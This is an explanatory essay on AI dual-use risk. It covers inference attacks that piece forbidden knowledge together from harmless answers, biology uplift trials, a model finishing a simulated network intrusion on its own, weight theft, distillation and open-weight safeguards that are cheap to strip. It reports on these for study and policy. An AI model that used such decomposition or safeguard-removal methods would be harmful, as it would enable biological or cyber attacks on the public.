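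They distinguish two kinds of adversary. A jailbreaker wants the model to produce a forbidden text, so a classifier that reads the model's answers may catch it. An inferential adversary wants to learn something forbidden and doesn't care whether the model ever states it, so the conversation may contain nothing objectionable.

To measure what such a person gains, Glukhov and colleagues take a forbidden question q, the set of answers to it that would be dangerous, and the person's history h of exchanges with the model. Writing p(a | q) for how strongly the person believed answer a beforehand and p(a | h, q) for how strongly they believe it afterwards, the leakage is the sum, over the dangerous answers, of

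p(a | h, q) · log [ p(a | h, q) / p(a | q) ].

Multiplying by the final belief gives a low score to changes that leave that belief small. A rise from 10% to 90% confidence in a dangerous answer scores about 2, using natural logarithms, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores about 0.02, although both are ninefold. Becoming sure of a wrong and harmless answer adds nothing to the score.

Glukhov and colleagues then prove that if a safeguard keeps the expected leakage of any single exchange below ε, the leakage over k exchanges is at most kε plus a correction for dependence among the answers. The correction is zero if the answers are independent, or completely fixed, once the secret is known. They suggest this condition could hold where the model derives all its answers from one true value.

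The correction is the weak point. In the payroll example, each total by itself leaks almost nothing about the head of sales, so ε is tiny and nearly all the leakage is in the correction. Someone who knew her salary could work out either total from the other, so the two answers are not independent. Differential privacy needs no such correction, because the total privacy loss never exceeds the sum of the losses from each answer, whatever the questions are. In the theory for AI, the leakage is a plain sum only when the answers don't depend on each other in this way, and answers that do are the ones a provider most needs to worry about.

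The proposed defence adapts a technique for protecting people who answer surveys. The system passes on each of the model's answers with probability t and otherwise returns a blank, where t is ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak. Suppose that maximum is 2 and the provider wants to limit total leakage to 1 over ten exchanges. Then ε is 0.1 and t is 0.05, so even if the correction is zero, all users, including honest ones, get an average of one answer in twenty.

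A provider could apply this only to sensitive subjects, but the losses would then fall on people who work on nearby problems, such as vaccine researchers. Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general limit for any safeguard that meets their standard. Roughly, an answer can be very useful to an honest person only if what they want to know is far from what the adversary wants to know, or if the answer would also steer the adversary towards a harmless conclusion. In tests on existing models, the researchers recovered restricted knowledge more effectively by combining innocuous answers than by using a common type of jailbreak.

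### Where a model differs from a payroll

The company knows it is hiding 20 salaries, but a model's provider has no such list. Glukhov and colleagues' definitions start with a set of forbidden questions and the dangerous answers to each. Somebody has to write these down first, and it is hard to list everything a general-purpose model can do. The provider also has to assume something about what the person already knows, because a routine fact about cell cultures is useless to a novice but may be the last thing an expert needs to know. A safeguard designed for the best-informed adversary would have to treat most of a field as dangerous.

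A payroll database is the only source of the salaries, so a limit on what leaks from it limits what anyone can learn. But much of what a model can explain is also in textbooks. If a provider stops answering, the person can look up the rest, so the provider's accounting of what it has disclosed is a poor measure of what they end up knowing. Refusing to repeat public facts therefore adds less safety than the theory implies, though it may still add some, because a person who has to search alone can get stuck in the blind alleys that Warren had in mind.

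The budget itself doesn't transfer to general-purpose AI. A single budget for everyone protects a database against people who pool their answers, but a model with hundreds of millions of users would exhaust one almost immediately. A provider would have to give each account its own budget, so a person with ten accounts would have ten budgets. Other companies would keep separate counts, and nobody would count the answers from an open-weight model running on a laptop. The trial judge in the Army case had seen the same problem with reporters, though the Army could at least reply that every request for a readiness rating had to come to the Army.

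### Reading the whole history

A provider need not judge requests one at a time. It can keep logs, group them by account and have a person or a classifier review the whole series. This helps, within limits. A payroll clerk who saw both of the manager's questions would spot what he was doing at once. Someone who spends an evening working steadily towards a dangerous subject from one account leaves a much clearer trail than any single message would, and many people who mean harm will be careless or in a hurry.

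A person can spread the questions over months, several accounts or several companies, so that no provider can see the whole series. Most series could also come from someone with an innocent purpose. A student preparing for a virology exam may ask the same questions in the same order as someone who intends harm, so a provider that reads a very large number of histories will raise many false alarms.

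Refusals can also leak information, even when a database takes its past answers into account. Suppose it has disclosed that the highest bonus among Ann, Ben and Carl is 9,000, and the same person then asks for the highest bonus between Ann and Ben. If the answer is also 9,000, the database can safely give it, because either of them might have received that bonus. If the answer is lower, it would reveal that Carl got the 9,000, so the database refuses. But a person who understands this rule can infer the same fact from the refusal. Similarly, a provider that answers nine questions and blocks the tenth may show the person which piece of information to look for elsewhere.

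In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) raises a more basic objection to relying on conversations. Everything in a chat history comes from the user, who can invent a job, a laboratory and a reason for asking. He proposes that providers refuse borderline requests by default and open each category of knowledge to users who verify themselves outside the conversation, with identity documents for moderate risks or, for example, a biosafety certificate for high ones. People who split a harmful question into ordinary ones would then need real credentials as well as clever wording. The scheme was untested when he wrote, but he estimated that even a crude version, which required verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries. This estimate is encouraging for biology but not for code review.

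Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist of parts that are all needed for harmless work. Quist's keystone principle has the same problem, since it helps only if officials can find a piece to keep secret with acceptable disruption. The Army could classify each unit's rating with little inconvenience to anyone but reporters. If every piece is taught in an ordinary biology degree, a provider must either leave all of them open or ask the students for identification.

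## Experiments on interactive help: what a model adds to a document

When NIH denies a request for genomes, it withholds a file. The file has the same contents for every reader, so officials can judge once how dangerous it is and who should have it. It can't give further help to a reader who gets stuck halfway through.

A model can adapt its help to what each person asks next. Someone repairing a dishwasher can follow every step in the manual and still have a leak. With a model, they can describe the leak, send a photograph, try a suggestion and come back if it fails. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, contrasts typing a question and getting everything synthesized with searching for the pieces alone and probably failing.

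How much interactive help matters for weapons depends on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI help than with other sources alone. Researchers usually measure it by randomly splitting people into two groups and letting only one use a model.

### Skill that texts do not convey

Much of what a good laboratory worker knows is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and by watching others rather than from texts. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, gives the example of moving a tiny amount of liquid from one container to another. The result depends on the angle of the tip, the speed of the hand and even the humidity of the room, and students sometimes need fifty attempts. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people also learn as apprentices. Instructions for most of the techniques relevant to biological weapons have been in print for decades, so she thinks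 finding them isn't the hard part.

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and others hold that this kind of expertise has limited weapons programmes more than secrecy has. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites her work in calling specialized expertise and tacit knowledge one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. Young physicists at Livermore designed a credible atomic bomb from public sources, which is consistent with this view because nobody asked them to build it. If the view is right, restricting access to documents was never the main safeguard, and a model that only makes documents easier to find changes little.

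Some biologists think their colleagues rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak object that the term can cover whatever know-how an experiment requires, and that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both sides are arguing from laboratory experience, but an experiment can test whether a model can do some of a mentor's job.

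### 153 novices in a laboratory

In the first experiments, in 2024, RAND and OpenAI each asked people to plan a biological attack, some with a model and some with only the internet. Neither found a statistically significant advantage for the model. The studies involved no laboratory work, and the models they used are now far out of date.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) moved the test into a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Each could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other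 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

Staff taught the participants laboratory safety and gave everyone four hours of practice using models before dividing them into groups. Participants then worked on their own, with goals rather than instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks that together stand in for producing a virus.

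Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

This result surprised most of the specialists who had made forecasts, but it is compatible both with models being useless to novices and with models being quite useful. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. So few people in either group finished that, by their later calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

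Other measurements from the trial suggest that models helped modestly. The researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group got through 21 of them. On one of the core tasks, people with models succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have reduced a novice's chance of success or more than doubled it. A tenfold effect looks very unlikely for those models and participants.

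Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, as the tacit-knowledge view would predict, since a video shows what the work should look like. Over the weeks, participants with models came to think less of the models' help, while those without became more convinced that a model would have made the difference.

A second possible explanation is that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, their analysis of the participants' transcripts for SecureBio and RAND. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told the Hindustan Times for *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong. Novices are badly placed to notice such errors, discard the suggestion and ask again, as an expert would have done.

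If novices failed because they lacked manual skill, better answers would help them only a little, but if they failed because the answers were wrong, novices should succeed more often as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice on the same work. Probably both explanations were true of different people on different days, but the trial wasn't designed to separate them.

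Hong and colleagues also simplified some of the work and supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. A person acting alone would have to obtain these without attracting attention, so the trial can't show that even the nine successful novices could have done the work on their own. It also can't show what a model does for a trained biologist.

In an account published by METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the trial reports that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while the participants were still at work. The account proposes running such trials about twice a year and letting companies release models in between, on the condition that they can tighten safeguards later if a trial finds something alarming. Companies can do that with models they host, but for an open-weight model the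 trial would have to come before the release.

### The same kind of help on a screen

Zhang and colleagues studied work done entirely on a computer and found a much larger effect. Their 57 participants were all novices in biology. Ten, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, spent two months on difficult biology questions, alternating between tasks with a choice of models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with models or with only the internet. There were eight sets of tasks, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours.

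With models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and others have repeated the phrase, but the figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in the two groups. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high, still well above the ratio of 1.4 from the laboratory.

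The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI help.

On one of the eight sets, a long design problem, novices with models did no better than those without (53% against 58%). The researchers had given every participant the published paper explaining how to approach the problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this changed the task from finding the right literature to reading it. If so, a good part of what a model adds is finding the right document and pulling out what matters, and it adds much less for someone who already has the document. But this result is shaky because the models had not been given the paper, some refused to answer, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

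Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. Newer models may have widened the gap. The Hindustan Times reports that on a 322-question troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22%, the novices using models in Zhang's study averaged 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%.

Nearly 90% of the participants with models indicated no difficulty getting past the safeguards. This is discouraging for anyone relying on refusals in biology, though the participants were answering test questions with models from 2025.

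Zhang and colleagues show that a model helps beginners correctly answer questions written by specialists. They marked the answers against a key, so the scores don't establish whether a person could act on those answers in a laboratory. The scores on six of the eight sets depend on the ten people without technical training, so one unusually able or persistent person could have shifted them considerably.

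### Later models, experts and robots

Evidence with 2026 models is still thin. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial by Reflection, an AI company that was preparing to release a model called Beam. Ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Reviewers checked each plan against 14 points that a workable plan would need to cover. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

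The study's design supports only limited conclusions. Nobody in it worked from the internet alone, so it compares two models and does not measure uplift over internet access. Uniformly poor plans would be somewhat reassuring, but the company acknowledges that, with twenty people and one extreme score, the difference between the groups is not statistically significant. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Hong's trial, with models from mid-2025, remains the main laboratory evidence on novices.

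People with some training may gain more from a model than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that basic university-level training in biology may be enough, because it lets people ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In 2026 Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctoral-level training. Those with a model wrote significantly better plans than those with only the internet, although the reviewers judged even the best plan less than fully workable. If trained people do gain more, trials on beginners understate what a model can add, and a credential check would admit the people the model helps more. However, there are far fewer trained people than novices, and they have more to lose by misusing a model.

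Machines may also do some of the manual work that a beginner can't. *ABC-Bench* (2026) had a model write the control program for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine biology procedure. The model's programs contained mistakes in the robot's command language, but it corrected each one at the first attempt when shown the error messages. The robot then completed the procedure in all three real runs. Three runs of one routine procedure are little evidence about harder ones, and people still had to provide and stock the robot and pass along the error messages.

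In a larger project, reported in early 2026 by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments to make a common research protein more cheaply. Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them, and the cost fell to 40% below the previous record. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people still chose the problem and set the limits, and that part of the largest single improvement came from better materials that the human team supplied. The model therefore replaced much of the skilled planning, and the robots much of the skilled handling, but at a company that already had both. Someone without access to such a laboratory gets only the model's text.

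### Attacks on a simulated company

Coordinated disclosure protects the details of one flaw at a time. It works because serious flaws have been hard to find, so if the finder and the vendor keep quiet, outsiders are unlikely to learn of a flaw before a fix is ready. A model that can find flaws by itself undermines this, and if it can also exploit them, attackers no longer need much skill.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the second ability with a simulated corporate network. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first looking over the network to taking full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next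 best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six out of ten attempts, according to TokenFeed, a news site. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* gives the same figure, dates AISI's update to 13 May, and adds that the model was the first to complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system. Both accounts are second-hand. Even if the figures are correct, ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer version was better, because two equally good versions would produce a gap this large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five.

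The more important limit is that AISI tested the model in a simulation. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* reports that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A company with alert staff and up-to-date software might stop an attack that succeeds in a simulation, but a chain of dental clinics might not. The test does show that a model can link dozens of steps together without a person choosing each one, which no trial in biology has come close to showing. But no human attackers took part, with or without help, so the test measures what the model can do, not how much it would help a thief of a given skill.

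### Ten thousand flaws, one embargo at a time

Anthropic (2026) said when it announced Mythos Preview in April that the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave the model to about fifty partners instead of releasing it publicly, so that they could search their own software and other critical programs first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic wrote that the speed of finding flaws used to limit security work, but the limit is now how quickly people can verify, disclose and repair them. In June, the company extended access to about 150 more organizations.

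In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier welcomes the discoveries but notes that vendors had patched almost none of the flaws. He complains that Anthropic asks readers to trust its figures without releasing the details, and he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

Some secrecy is unavoidable while the flaws remain unrepaired. Anthropic could still let independent specialists check a sample under embargo, and until somebody does, the figure of 10,000 is a company's claim about its own product. The low number of repairs is consistent with Anthropic's account of a bottleneck, but also with a list padded with flaws less serious than their labels suggest. AISI's results are some evidence against Schneier's view that Mythos doesn't stand out, although breaking into a network is a different task from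 reading code for mistakes. If he is right, restricting this one model achieves less, since people could find the same flaws with another.

Even a much smaller number would strain the usual procedure. Suppose someone uses a model to find and report sixty serious flaws in the dental clinics' booking system, and the maintainer needs two working days to confirm, repair and test each one. Project Zero usually allows 90 days, which gives her about 64 working days, enough for 32 repairs. At the deadline, the finder has to either publish the other 28 flaws, which anyone could then exploit, or keep them secret for longer. Publishing exposes the clinics' patients, and waiting removes the pressure that made the deadline useful. Repairing the worst flaws first helps if somebody has ranked them correctly.

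An embargo also protects less than it did. It binds only the people who know about the flaw, and someone else can find it independently by running a similar model on the same code. Once a fix is released, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. A model speeds up that comparison, so clinics that put off installing an update have less time before an attacker knows how to exploit the flaw.

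Disclosure is still useful under these conditions, since a vendor can't fix a flaw nobody reports, but keeping a flaw secret protects users for less time. Short embargoes, automatic updates, and repairs that a model drafts and a person checks all become more valuable, as does giving defenders a capable model before attackers have one. Repairing a flaw also removes it for everyone. If a program contains a limited number of serious mistakes, a period of intense repair could leave it safer than before, as long as the repairs don't introduce new ones.

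### Why the two fields give different answers

Part of the difference arises because Hong and colleagues measured how much a model helps a beginner, while AISI measured what a model can do alone. An equivalent of AISI's test in biology would connect a model to an automated laboratory and leave it to work, which *ABC-Bench* tried only on a small scale. The age of the models also matters, because Hong's participants used models from 2025 and AISI tested one from 2026.

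The rest comes from the nature of the work. Software is text that runs on a computer, so a model can read what it is attacking, try something, see an error message within seconds and try again as often as needed. In a laboratory, the model depends on a person to carry out its advice and report what happened. The result may take days to arrive and may be wrong because of a handling error. Zhang's results fit this explanation, since beginners gained far more on biological work that they could do at a computer. The robot example in *ABC-Bench* also fits, because the mistakes were in a program and the model corrected them after the researchers showed it the error messages.

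The barrier in biology therefore depends partly on equipment. When a person can hire a robot and have a model direct it, the tacit skill that Olvera describes matters less, and the robot's owner can ask what the order is for.

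## The record of copying: leaks, imitation and open weights

A company that rents out laboratory robots can question its customers because they have to come to it. The owner of an AI model can do the same while nobody else has the weights. How long access controls on a model stay effective therefore depends on how well the owner prevents copying and how soon someone else offers a model about as good.

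### What it takes to make a second one

Someone who steals a kilogram of highly enriched uranium can get more only by stealing again or running an enrichment plant, which is large, expensive and hard to hide. Pathogens are easier to copy because they reproduce. A single cell of the harmless gut bacteria used in school biology lessons, dividing every half-hour, has about a million descendants after ten hours. But the grower needs equipment and some skill, and a culture can die, become contaminated or change as it multiplies.

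Datasets and model weights are among the easiest things to copy. A copy of a file is identical to the original and costs almost nothing to make, and anyone who has one can make many more.

A model's size slows copying a little. A model with a trillion parameters (learned numbers), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries a gigabit (a billion bits) per second moves it in about 2.2 hours. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Forkast (2026), so it would take a little over six hours at the same rate.

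Because the weights are so large, an owner can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic. Suppose ten thousand customers are using a model at the same time, and each receives 250 bytes of text a second, which is faster than anyone can read. Together they need 20 megabits per second. If the owner caps the connection at that rate, a thief using all of it would need 4.6 days to remove a terabyte, and every customer would lose service in the meantime. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights. The cap works less well for a very popular service, which has to send out much more text.

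### Strong encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software is the closest precedent for controlling weights, because it is also a file that has many legitimate uses and that governments wanted to keep from their enemies. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Vermeer recounts that the US government was practically the only American user until the 1970s. Then businesses began to need secure computer links, and publicly funded academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages.

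The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. It then warned a professional society that a planned symposium on cryptography would break the arms-export rules. The warning led to bad press and hearings in Congress. In 1979 the agency instead negotiated with universities, which accepted that some review of their research was legitimate. Vermeer credits this agreement with the early success of the controls.

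The agreement did not last, because many more people came to need encryption. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally could not export it unless someone kept a spare key for officials. In the 1990s the usual export limit was a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 machines.

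In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon reached other countries, and federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case without charges. US export rules on encryption covered software but not printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later Zimmermann's company printed the code of a newer version, and supporters in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

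Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued the government after it told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and two of three appeal judges agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the export rules first. From January 2000, companies could export most strong encryption products after a single technical review.

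Commercial pressure probably mattered as much as the lawsuit. Banks, shops and hospitals were moving onto the internet, and American software firms were losing sales to foreign rivals that faced no such limits. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages.

Vermeer thinks the controls very probably did limit the spread of strong encryption around the world, but motivated users, who may have worried the NSA most, could still get it. The controls also harmed ordinary users by slowing the adoption of encryption inside the United States and leading engineers to build weak "export-grade" options into shared standards. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make many websites use these options, fifteen years after the reason for them had gone. Vermeer also links export-grade encryption to flaws that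 came to light in 2023 in a radio standard for emergency services.

Unreleased AI weights are easier to control than encryption was. The mathematics behind PGP was public, so a good programmer anywhere could write an equivalent. Nobody can write a leading model's weights by hand, so a foreign group has to spend a great deal on training its own model or get hold of the file. Exporting the weights as a printed book, as was done with PGP's source code, wouldn't work, since a trillion one-byte numbers, printed as two characters each at 3,000 characters a page, would fill about 670 million pages.

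The constitutional argument may also be weaker against an export order like the one US officials issued in June 2026 for two of Anthropic's models. A person wrote Bernstein's code and other programmers could read it, but nobody can read the computer-generated numbers in a weights file in the same way. Once a developer has published weights, though, an export rule has the same problem as the rule on PGP did, and a model that writes programs is much more useful to a criminal than an email program.

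### Leaks and thefts

In February 2023 Meta set up an access process similar to NIH's for its LLaMA models. Researchers applied, Meta reviewed each application, and those it approved agreed to use the weights only for noncommercial research. About a week later somebody posted a link to download the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people were already adapting the model on their own computers. That July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, with open weights.

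A smaller leak followed in January 2024, when somebody posted a model that closely resembled one the French company Mistral was selling as a service. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an employee of an early customer had leaked an old version.

The Mistral leak, and very probably the Meta leak, came from someone with legitimate access. Any access control can fail this way, but the failure does much more damage when the thing leaked can be copied perfectly. If the 8,902 people approved by the Select Agent Program each held a copy of a model's weights instead, and each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that the weights stayed secret for the whole year would be about 41%. When a laboratory worker takes a vial home, the authorities have one vial to look for, whereas a single leak of weights makes them available to everyone.

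Leading closed models have a better record. No company has publicly reported that the weights of its strongest model were stolen. Outsiders managed to use Mythos Preview in 2026, but they did not take its weights. This is good evidence that nobody has stolen such a model and posted it online, because people would have noticed, as they did with LLaMA.

The public record of copying is poor evidence about spies. An intelligence service would keep a stolen model to itself. The company might never notice the theft, because it would still have the original, or it might prefer not to announce it. Suppose, as a guess, that nine in ten thefts by people who publish what they take become known, but only one in five thefts by spies. The chance that three thefts would all stay hidden is then one in a thousand for people who publish and about half for spies (0.8³ = 0.51).

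Companies' ability to resist a careful thief is a better guide. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 is for a company that is a powerful state's top target.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the leading AI companies at about level 3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, guessed that most were finishing level 2 and approaching level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Both estimates are informed guesses because, as the speaker acknowledged, companies don't publish this information. If these guesses are roughly right, a well-funded intelligence service that tried hard enough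 could probably take the weights from most of these companies. Level 3 may also protect less than it did in 2024, because a criminal gang with a model that can work through a 32-step network attack is no longer limited to its members' skills.

A company can keep its model weights on a few secured servers and monitor what leaves them. A rival might do nearly as well with the company's training methods, which are harder to guard because they exist in code, documents and employees' memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 ways to obtain such know-how and warns that some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation or picked up from a glimpse of a screen. RAND nonetheless considers the problem manageable, partly because the precautions at its lower security levels are ordinary good practice that most leading developers may already follow. Those precautions would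 stop casual leaks, but engineers also change employers and take what they know with them.

### Imitation

Someone can copy part of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, records the answers, and trains another model to answer similarly. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it with only accounts on the service.

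In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The average of about 670 exchanges per account would not look odd for a busy programmer. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't easily check the claim because the evidence comes from Anthropic's own logs. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the US president's science adviser has also accused Moonshot of distillation.

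How much a competitor gains this way is uncertain, because the method passes on only the abilities that appear in the answers. Some evidence comes from Kimi K3, which AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested in July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results. One of the tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web-page programs and scores how far a model gets towards a working attack.

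The leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 24%. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any program, while the best of the other models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is plausible because a company that serves a model blocks most requests for working attacks, which leaves an imitator few good examples to learn from. But a shortage of computing power or of expertise in training models for this work could also explain it. The comparison also exaggerates what the public can get from the American models, because the agencies tested them with their outer safeguards switched off. The estimate for Kimi K3 is less certain because it rests on this one test.

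If The Decoder is right, safeguards on a served model also make the abilities they cover harder to copy, but they can't prevent copying of its other abilities. A cap on traffic doesn't help, because customers pay for the answers, and a company could rule out distillation altogether only if it stopped selling access.

### Release on purpose

Most people who hold a capable model's weights downloaded them from a developer that offered them, without theft or imitation. Users have good reasons to want open weights. AISI's comparison of open and closed models lists private use with no data going back to the developer, low cost, and a model that no company can alter or withdraw. Some safety research also needs the weights. But because no company can withdraw the model, the developer can't reverse its decision to release it.

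In October 2026, Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, said her team had tested several open-weight models for biological risks and found that their abilities were close to those of leading models and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. She also called getting information out of a model one small step on a long path to an attack. That fits the laboratory trial in Boston, where few novices completed the work with only a model's answers to help them.

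Developers can't recall a model's weights once they are public, so the model needs careful testing before release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, propose four practices for this testing. They reviewed 37 families of models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that only one met all four and most met none. Developers could hardly have followed proposals made after their models were released, but the result shows how far ordinary testing is from what these researchers think a permanent release needs.

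If open-weight models were many years behind the best closed ones, none of this would matter much. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, collects its measurements of the gap on a page called *Open-weight models*, and AISI published its own for cyber skills in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Who measured, and when | Abilities compared | How far open-weight models trailed |
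|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's July figure comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as closed models from February. On the simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has only a few such networks. It also warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Epoch AI's October figure, for the newer GLM-5.3, suggests that the gap in cyber skills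 was still not closing by autumn, though its index differs from AISI's tests.

A lag in months can also make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. By Epoch AI's general measure, the four-month lag amounted to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which users would notice. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, points out that CAISI and Epoch AI both run models in a simple, uniform setup, whereas developers train their models to work inside particular coding tools, so neither measures exactly what a customer gets.

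A model that lags behind the leading ones can still be dangerous for a particular task. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

### What a few months are worth

AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can act before everyone else has something similar. The dental clinics' maintainer needs 120 working days, or about five and a half months, to fix her sixty flaws at two working days each. If she gets a restricted model on the day it is ready and similar open weights come out six months later, she finishes just in time. If they come out after four months, about sixteen flaws are still unfixed.

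The newsletter that rated the companies' security also notes that detection and countermeasures take longer to scale up against biological threats than against computer attacks. A health ministry can't develop and stockpile a vaccine in five months for a danger it has only just recognized. Access controls also don't account for the whole delay, since open-weight developers would probably trail anyway for lack of chips and money.

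Hardware adds some delay for people who want to run a model in private. At a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory. The chips in AI data centres hold roughly 100 to 300 gigabytes each, so running it takes between ten and thirty of them. Few individuals can buy that much equipment, but they can rent it or pay a company that already runs the model. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the developers' own prices, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. A hosting company could watch for misuse, though a customer can look for one that doesn't. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer were a year or less behind the best models.

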